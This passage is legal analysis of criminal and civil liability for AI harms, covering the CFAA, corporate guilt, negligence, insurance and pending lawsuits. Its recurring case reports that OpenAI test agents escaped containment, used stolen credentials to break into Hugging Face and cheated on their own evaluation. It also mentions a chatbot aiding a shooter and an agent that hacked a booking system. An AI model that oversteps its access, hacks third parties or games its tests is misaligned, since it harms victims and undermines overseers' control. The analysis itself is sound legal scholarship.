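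These cases suggest that the reply to Matthias is right in principle but harder to apply to an organisation. One person, Knoller, had both received the warnings and held the dogs' leads. In a company, one engineer may disable a safeguard while someone else sees the alert, and perhaps neither knows enough to be reckless.

The cases also all involve deaths, for which the law has offences based on recklessness or negligence. Theft and fraud usually have no careless version, and Voss says, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." In the Hugging Face case, someone at OpenAI may well deserve blame for letting the tests continue, but there may be no crime to charge them with. This gap differs from the one Matthias described because legislators could fill it by creating an offence. Filling Matthias's gap would mean punishing people for things they had no way to prevent.

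Krook describes how Matthias's gap could remain. An AI agent could hire people through an online labour platform and give each a small task that seems innocent, such as delivering a parcel. If the agent goes beyond its instructions, or nobody can identify the user, the police may find only couriers who did not know they were part of a crime. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm. This would give the police someone to charge, but courts could also convict a courier who had no idea what was in the parcel.

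### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal hacking statute. Critics have traditionally complained that it covers too much. The simplest relevant offence under it is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The table separates what a prosecutor could prove about the agents from what a prosecutor could prove about OpenAI and its staff.

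| Element of the offence | The agents | OpenAI and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| A person ("whoever") | No | Yes |
| Access to a protected computer, which includes almost any computer connected to the internet | Yes, they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers | Only through the agents |
| No authorisation | Yes, they used stolen credentials | Yes, Hugging Face had not given OpenAI permission |
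| Intent to access without authorisation | Arguably, since some noted that the target was outside their assignment | No known evidence |
| Information obtained | Yes, including private code | Yes, in the sense that agents stored stolen files on OpenAI's systems |

No column meets every requirement, because the agents are not persons and the people did not intend the access. Prosecutors can't easily weaken the requirement of intent. Under the Department of Justice's manual, which Johnson quotes, they should be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. On the published evidence, OpenAI's staff did not learn that their agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended.

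Ohm's substitution treats the agents' apparent intent as a person's. Voss reports that a writer for the legal website Above the Law made a similar argument, treating the models' purpose as the intent that the statute requires. Voss replies that this would amount to making the agent a person. It need not, because a court could attribute an agent's conduct to a company without giving the agent any legal status, as Gervais and Nay propose. But no court has attributed a guilty mind to a company in this way, and American judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about the scope of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

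Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would necessarily help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Other lawyers think a conviction is more likely. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, rely on a provision that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model could be reckless if its safeguards were deliberately disabled and it had some route to the internet. Their firm, Ballard Spahr, advises companies on this risk.

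But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, as Voss objects. The provision fits a student who breaks into a university's server to read exam questions and accidentally crashes it, because the student meant to get in and was careless about the consequences. If OpenAI was reckless, it was reckless about whether its agents would get in at all.

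The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't solve this problem, because neither involved a program that chose a target its operator had never considered. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university and military computers and caused more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that Porsche had meant to send to a car but that damaged the car's system. Both cases show that a defendant who intended the access can be liable for damage they didn't intend.

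The statute's other offences fit no better. One requires intent to defraud, but the agents' deception was aimed mainly at the scorer they expected OpenAI to use. Another covers someone who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage, so it requires even more intent than the recklessness provision.

Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that after several incidents no company can. By 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents (LawAI, 2026).

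Kajunju's argument gives good reason to think that developers now know about the risk, but they can know that something may happen without knowing that it is happening. A construction company with a hundred sites knows that some of its workers will probably be hurt next year, yet it does not knowingly injure them. The argument would therefore support an offence based on recklessness better than a charge under the CFAA. It could establish knowledge in an extreme case, for example if a developer repeated the July tests without changes and the same attack was practically certain to follow. The argument is also weaker for the July attack itself, because the other developers disclosed their incidents afterwards. A prosecutor would have to rely on what OpenAI had seen in its own tests.

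Politicians have focused on that evidence. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, said the decision to continue testing was reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Rep. Casar's office (2026) accused OpenAI of "improper sandboxing" in a letter. The ExploitGym paper could also help a prosecutor. Voss reports that when its researchers tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt to exploit a weakness.

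OpenAI could answer that developers routinely reduce these safeguards to measure what a model can do. Voss compares this to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which does not make the crash a crime. The comparison fits the decision to remove the safeguards, but a crash test takes place on a closed track. The better criticism of OpenAI is that it had reason to think its test environment was not closed off.

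An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI. It creates no new offence, and its wording is about people who use AI to gain illegal access, which fits criminals who direct agents better than a developer that loses control of them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At the hearing, Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).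 This describes strict civil liability well, but it doesn't explain when a company that pays for the damage should also be convicted of a crime.

State authorities are investigating too. Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

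Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a different kind of case, in which a human is accused of committing the crime with a chatbot's help. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later, after prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

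The theory is that ChatGPT aided the crime. In Florida, as in most places, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports Uthmeier's allegation that the chatbot gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked the chatbot when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract media attention.

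OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

Uthmeier's "if" helps a prosecutor less than Ohm's does. A human who answered these questions would be guilty only if they intended to help with the shooting. A librarian who tells a stranger when the campus is busiest has not aided a murder unless the librarian knows what the stranger is planning and wants it to succeed. If ChatGPT were a person, a prosecutor would still have to prove its intent. And even if ChatGPT were guilty, OpenAI would not be guilty without a rule that attributes the chatbot's crimes to the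 company.

The company's own intent is hard to prove as well. Just Security's guide contrasts two federal cases. In the first, prosecutors gathered evidence that Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached customers in avoiding its filters. Officers of the company were convicted or pleaded guilty. In the second, prosecutors accused the delivery company FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

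OpenAI looks more like FedEx, since it offered a general service and nobody there is known to have tailored it to killers. The main difference is that ChatGPT gave more specific help, answering one user's questions, while FedEx carried sealed boxes. An employee who had written those answers while reading the whole conversation would be in serious legal trouble. But a program wrote them, so a prosecutor would still have to show what people at OpenAI knew and wanted.

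English courts have considered a chatbot's encouragement in a criminal case, but only when sentencing the human. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered royal grounds with a crossbow in 2021, had told his AI companion that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Krook notes that the judge found such encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not address the liability of the chatbot or its developer. Under English law, a few words of encouragement can make a human an accomplice, provided they intend to encourage the crime.

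Uthmeier has also argued that OpenAI should have warned the police about the conversations. Criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where there is a duty to act. Florida subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, as well as lists of managers and staff. In September, Perry reported, Uthmeier acknowledged that the state cannot imprison a company and said that his office was examining how much executives knew.

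That month, CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the investigation as ongoing and reported no charges. The investigation had also grown to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. A later filing, reported in Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), was part of the state's separate civil suit.

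Meanwhile, Uthmeier asked for a new law under which companies that own, control or distribute an AI product would face criminal penalties if the product took part in a crime. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is not a silent tool." Although he describes the chatbot as a participant, the company would be the defendant. His request for a new law suggests that he sees limits in existing law.

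### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind, so courts convict it by attributing a human's act and mental state to it. In the United States, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. English law is narrower and generally requires that a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their authority. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that both approaches require a human with a guilty mind.

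If OpenAI's agents had been employees, a court applying the American rule would probably have convicted them and might have convicted OpenAI, depending on whether they acted within the scope of their work and to benefit the company. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose analogy Voss describes, compares a nightclub's bouncer who is too rough at the door with one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The nightclub is liable only for the first bouncer's violence. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the goal the company had set. But they pursued it by cheating on OpenAI's own test, and a false score would have misled the company instead of benefiting it.

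Prosecutors can sometimes combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, so that it could not escape liability by dividing information among departments. This would help prosecutors against OpenAI, where one team saw agents misusing a server in May and other staff handled an alert in June. But even combined, the employees knew only of a risk, because none of them knew that agents were entering Hugging Face.

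The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would let courts find a company guilty without identifying a human who committed the crime. In his view, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, a court should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, as it would an employee's. The court could then infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who now works on AI liability, calls this elegant but objects that such patterns may be difficult to prove. Slabe also thinks the approach would ignore what matters most, the quality of the company's precautions, because these have no bearing on guilt when a company is answering for what its agent did.

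### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's alternative is to punish the company for its own failure to take precautions. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it was careful.

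Criminal law is useful because damages compensate victims without condemning the conduct, and victims may have their own reasons not to sue. Slabe notes that Hugging Face, which depends on good relations with larger AI companies, responded to the attack by forming a partnership with OpenAI. A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim doesn't sue. After a conviction, a court could also order the company to withdraw a model or run a supervised safety programme.

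The template is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Similar offences already covered bribery and tax evasion. American law has fewer direct equivalents, but Slabe cites *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld a senior officer's conviction for violations that others had committed, but allowed a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent them. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case about its failure to maintain adequate controls against money laundering.

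Slabe's proposed offence departs from the British model by starting from harm rather than from a crime, such as fraud or bribery, that another person has committed. This avoids any inquiry into the AI system's mind, but it also removes the requirement of an underlying crime, which separated wrongful harm from ordinary harm. A trading system may lawfully cost a competitor millions, and a good diagnostic system will still miss some tumours. Under Slabe's offence, their developers would have to prove in a criminal court that they had been careful.

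Legislators could restrict the offence to conduct that would be criminal if a human had done it, which would turn Ohm's substitution into a legal test. But most crimes are partly defined by intent, so a court would have to imagine what a human in the AI system's place would have been thinking. A list of specific harms, such as unauthorised access to computers or physical injury, would be easier to apply.

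Dropping the requirement of an intended benefit makes more sense, because a fraudulent salesperson usually brings the employer money, whereas OpenAI's agents were undermining its test. The requirement that a defendant both develop and deploy the system is less convincing. It fits OpenAI in July, but many businesses deploy models that another company trained. A bank that carelessly gave a purchased agent access to its customers' accounts would have a defence simply because it had not developed the model. The statute would need to hold each company responsible for the precautions within its control.

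Any trial would centre on the defence of reasonable precautions. OpenAI could point to its isolated test environment and to the normal practice of reducing safeguards in such tests. Prosecutors would ask why it let the June run continue and resumed testing after agents had overloaded its server. Companies have had years of experience and government guidance to learn what good controls against bribery look like. There is much less agreement about controls for AI agents, so a developer might not know in advance what a jury would consider reasonable. Slabe's claim that a responsible developer would have little to worry about is therefore optimistic, at least until standards settle.

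The British record suggests that such offences can work mainly through settlements. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £500 million in England to resolve allegations that included failure to prevent bribery. The next year a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company that had contested its case, but the company was by then dormant and the court imposed no penalty. Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and says the aim is to change how companies behave.

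AI companies might change by doing more paperwork. Cohen and colleagues already advise them to document every decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. Writing down the reasons for disabling a safeguard may make an engineer reconsider, but it can also merely justify a decision that was already made.

Criminal liability could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its own intrusions only because it searched its records, and a company facing prosecution would have a reason not to search. British prosecutors address this problem in bribery cases by offering more lenient settlements to companies that report themselves, and an offence for AI would need a similar incentive.

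## Civil liability for harm done by AI systems

Civil claimants usually do not have to prove a guilty mind. Civil liability can also affect what a developer does before any harm occurs. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, describes how liability gives injured people some recourse and how the risk of it leads companies to act with reasonable care.

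### How liability changes what a developer does

Suppose a developer is about to test a new model, and there is a 5 percent chance that its agents will escape and do $100 million of damage to other companies. Isolating the test properly would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 1 percent. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $5 million to $1 million. A developer that has to pay for all the damage would take the precaution, because spending $2 million saves it an expected $4 million, but a developer that never has to pay would save nothing by taking it.

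American judges sometimes make the same comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A court that knew the figures in the example would therefore find the developer negligent for skipping the precaution.

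Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. The table shows its expected costs under each rule.

| Rule | If it skips the precaution | If it takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million in damages | $2 million for the precaution |
| Strict liability | $5 million in damages | $2 million for the precaution and $1 million in damages |

Both rules lead the developer to take the precaution, but they differ on who bears the remaining $1 million of expected harm. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the developer can ignore it when deciding whether to run the test. A developer that valued the test at $2.5 million would run it, even though the precaution and the remaining expected harm together cost $3 million. Under strict liability the developer would cancel the test.

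Strict liability also works when the court doesn't know what precautions were available. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. OpenAI's engineers know far more about their test environment than a judge does, and under strict liability they would have a reason to look for improvements that no outsider has thought of.

The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects that American courts will not impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks liability for negligence can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

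### What a victim has to prove

An Australian man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer lost only a class, but someone with a larger loss would have to choose whom to sue (the man, the company that provided the agent, or the model's developer) and on what basis.

| Basis of the claim | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty with an AI agent |
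|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused the harm as a result | Standards of reasonable care for AI agents are still forming |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | A court may not regard software as a product, and a defect is hard to identify when behaviour varies between runs |
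| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | Courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives |
| Vicarious liability | Someone committed a wrong while acting for the defendant | An AI agent cannot legally commit a wrong |

Hugging Face could make a fairly strong negligence claim against OpenAI, given the warnings in May and June. Its greatest difficulty might be the kind of loss it suffered. American courts often refuse damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. A court might treat much of the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing credentials as purely financial. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue for such costs, but they must prove intentional access, as a prosecutor must.

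Product liability fits the case badly because OpenAI never released the research model that drove most of the attack, and so had not supplied it to anyone. It suits chatbots better. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida treated Character Technologies' chatbot app as a product and let a mother bring product liability claims against the company over her son's suicide.

A victim may not need to show what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is reasonable when that kind of failure rarely happens without carelessness. It would be weaker for an AI agent that misbehaved in an unusual way after its developer had tested it thoroughly.

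### When liability gives too little reason for care

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose the developer in the example has only $30 million. It can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it 4 percent of $30 million, or $1.2 million. That is less than the $2 million cost, so the developer skips the precaution, even though the danger to other companies hasn't changed.

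Under strict liability, this developer would need at least $50 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence it would need only $40 million, because taking the precaution removes the whole 5 percent chance of having to pay. A developer worth $45 million would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, so the stricter rule does not always produce more care.

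OpenAI could easily pay for a harm of $100 million. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a civil suit against OpenAI, values the company at over $850 billion. But much smaller companies can modify a freely available model or run risky agents, and a large company could place its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. An accident that costs others $1 billion would bankrupt a developer worth $1 billion, and so would one that costs them $1 trillion, so liability gives the developer no more reason to prevent the larger accident. It would do better financially to spend its safety budget on preventing moderate accidents that are more likely. Money also can't compensate people who have died, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working court to hear the case.

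The incentive also weakens when victims cannot prove who harmed them. If only 40 percent of victims in the example could trace the damage to the developer, the precaution would save the developer $1.6 million instead of $4 million, and the developer would again skip it. Hugging Face could not identify its intruders until OpenAI came forward, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions.

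Economists' standard answer to this problem is to increase the damages in the cases that victims prove. If victims succeed 40 percent of the time, damages of $250 million for a $100 million harm would restore the full incentive. But a larger award is more likely to exceed what the developer can pay. It also gives the developer more reason to destroy logs or avoid investigating its own agents.

Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify the defendant. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant had been harmed by a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but she could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That was reasonable because the pills were interchangeable. AI models differ in ability and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would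 make a careful developer pay for harm done by a careless competitor's model.

### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. No court could collect damages after the worst kind of accident, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

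In simplified form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the size of the uninsurable harm by the chance that the developer's conduct would cause it.
2. Estimate the chance that the same conduct would cause a smaller accident, for which a victim could sue.
3. Divide the first result by the second. The answer is the punitive damages to add when the smaller accident happens.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the same weakness will cause a smaller accident, the court should add $1 billion to the damages in that case. The added damages cost the developer $10 million in expectation, equal to the expected harm the catastrophe risk imposes on others.

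The Hugging Face attack could be a test case. A claimant would argue that agents able to escape, coordinate and break into a company might have shut down a hospital. OpenAI would reply that these agents were trying to get a score on a test, and that attacking a hospital would not have helped them do so. The court would have to decide how likely a similar failure was to cause far worse harm.

That estimate is the weakest part of the proposal. Expert estimates of catastrophic risks from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more, and an error in the probability changes the damages by the same factor. Insurers and regulators have to make similar guesses, though, and a court would at least have evidence about one real failure. Setting the damages at zero also implies an estimate of the risk, which is probably less accurate.

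Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles in the United States. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would have them do so without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident in the example did $5 million of damage, the punitive award would be 200 times that. Legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they couldn't override the Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

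The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If an AI system behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage, nobody would have had grounds to sue earlier. A developer with $30 million would not fear a $1 billion award much more than a $100 million one, so Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

### Compulsory insurance

Most countries require drivers to carry insurance because an ordinary driver can't pay for a serious crash. Legislators could require AI developers to do the same. If the developer with $30 million had to insure itself for $100 million, an insurer would charge about $5 million without the precaution and $1 million with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $4 million on its premium, as it would if it could pay the damages itself.

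Insurance premiums can encourage a developer to take a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. Car insurers can set premiums using records of millions of crashes, but there have been few large claims over AI agents. An insurer that cannot distinguish a good test environment from a bad one would charge the same premium for both, so developers could not lower their premiums by improving their test environments.

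Insurers also face the risk that many customers could claim at once. One driver's crash has little effect on the chance that another driver will crash, so a car insurer can predict its total costs fairly well. But a flaw in a popular AI model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from their business policies.

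No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe either, so compulsory insurance is most useful for harms that are too large for one developer to pay for but small enough for an insurance market to cover. The punitive damages Weil proposes could widen its effect, since an insurer liable for them would have to charge developers for catastrophic risk.

### Shared residual liability

Under a proposal called shared residual liability, the leading AI developers would jointly pay any damages that the responsible developer and its insurer could not. The nearest precedent is American nuclear power. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor they run, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

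In the running example, the developer with $30 million leaves $70 million unpaid. Suppose four other developers have to split it, at $17.5 million each. The precaution would then save each of them an expected $700,000, or $2.8 million together. With the first developer's expected saving of $1.2 million, the total is again $4 million. The five companies together would have enough reason to pay for the precaution, and the other four would want to inspect the first one's test environment.

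But each of the four companies would prefer the others to pay. The careless developer would have little reason to cooperate, since its competitors would bear most of the cost of an accident. The companies would need a way to enforce their standards, such as expelling a member, which would then lose its licence to operate. Nuclear operators did set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but they also had another motive, since a second accident could have turned the public against the whole industry.

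Competitors with the power to set one another's safety standards could use that power to keep out new companies or to agree to delay expensive precautions. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that AI companies have already lobbied for an exemption from antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from colluding. Senator Hawley rejected the idea at the September hearing. A government regulator could supervise the scheme, but part of the scheme's appeal was that the companies understand the technology better than a regulator does.

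Deciding who belongs in the group would also be difficult. The number of nuclear reactors is small and known. If membership depended on training a model above a certain size, a dangerous agent built on a smaller or foreign model would fall outside the scheme.

### Whether strict liability would become a covert ban

Some opponents of strict liability fear that it would stop AI development without any legislator voting for a ban. Suppose a model would produce $500 million in benefits to society, of which its developer would earn $50 million, and would cause $60 million in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $440 million better off. But if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't release the model.

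Something similar happened with vaccines in the United States. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market and created a danger of shortages. Congress responded by setting up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Congress also shielded manufacturers from many lawsuits.

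Defenders of strict liability can reply that most businesses earn only part of the value they create and still have to pay for the harm they do. If a model is worth subsidising, the government can subsidise it openly instead of leaving a few victims to bear the losses. But this reply holds only if the government would pay the subsidy and courts would assess damages reasonably accurately.

The risk of a covert ban is greatest when strict liability comes with compulsory insurance. If the law required $1 trillion of insurance and no insurer sold it, nobody could legally develop the models the law covered. That might be the right outcome if insurers refused because they had good evidence that the models were too dangerous, but they might also refuse because they had no evidence. If legislators want to prohibit a kind of AI, or require approval before its release, they can say so in a statute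 and let the public judge it.

A narrower rule would avoid much of the problem. Paul Ohm, whose comparison of the agents to employees came up at the same hearing, suggested strict liability for serious injury or death tied to an AI-related cyber incident, according to LaCasse. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China. Liability need not put American companies at a disadvantage within the United States, because a Chinese company selling there could also face lawsuits. Collecting damages from a foreign developer that merely published a model for anyone to download would be harder.

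### California's rule against blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (text at Public.Law), someone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026.

No defendant is known to have won with this argument, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee found one, Air Canada, that had tried it. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he complained, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

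The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the California bill because it might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Legislature, an amendment of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants can still use. The final version lets them present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault.

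The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying that its agents acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do. Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore reappear in a Californian court as an argument about foreseeability. The warnings in May and June would make that argument hard for OpenAI to win.

### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

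Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers, including by OpenAI's agents, and does not seek damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants sue over business practices that are unfair or that violate another statute. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's anti-hacking law. LASST can therefore use a criminal statute in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. LASST also says it can bring the case because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but only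 for spending that served the organisation's existing mission and was not part of preparing the lawsuit.

LASST's main difficulty will probably be proving knowledge. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", deliberately avoiding finding out. The published evidence doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening. LASST cites section 1714.46, but that section only removes a defense and doesn't help LASST prove what the staff knew.

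The order would also have to be specific enough to change what OpenAI does. LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack, an order in those words would not have prevented it. LASST also asks the court to stop unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and a judge could use that request to require better isolation or monitoring. OpenAI told CNBC that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

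California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and deceived the public about safety. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports an allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents.

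Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance. This is an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, and its usual remedy is an order to remove the danger. States have extended it to products, with mixed results. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a California nuisance case over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids. California would not have to calculate Hugging Face's losses to win on this ground, but it would have to show a danger to the public at large.

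According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them, and return money that people and organisations lost. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. Counting each of 80 losses of control as one violation would give a total of $200,000, and counting each of the 700 agents that joined the July attack would give $1.75 million. Neither sum would matter to OpenAI, though the total could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company had misled. The order to change its practices is therefore probably the more important remedy.

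OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers' similar problems are relevant to what a reasonable developer would have done, but they aren't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a broadcast had forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held that an entire industry can be careless.

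### Florida's civil suit over ChatGPT

Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave dangerous advice, encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. It also alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable.

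The Florida Attorney General's complaint makes four claims under the state's consumer protection statute, and others for negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, the return of profits, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida law, wilful violations include those where the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida also wants a ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy organisation that supports the suit.

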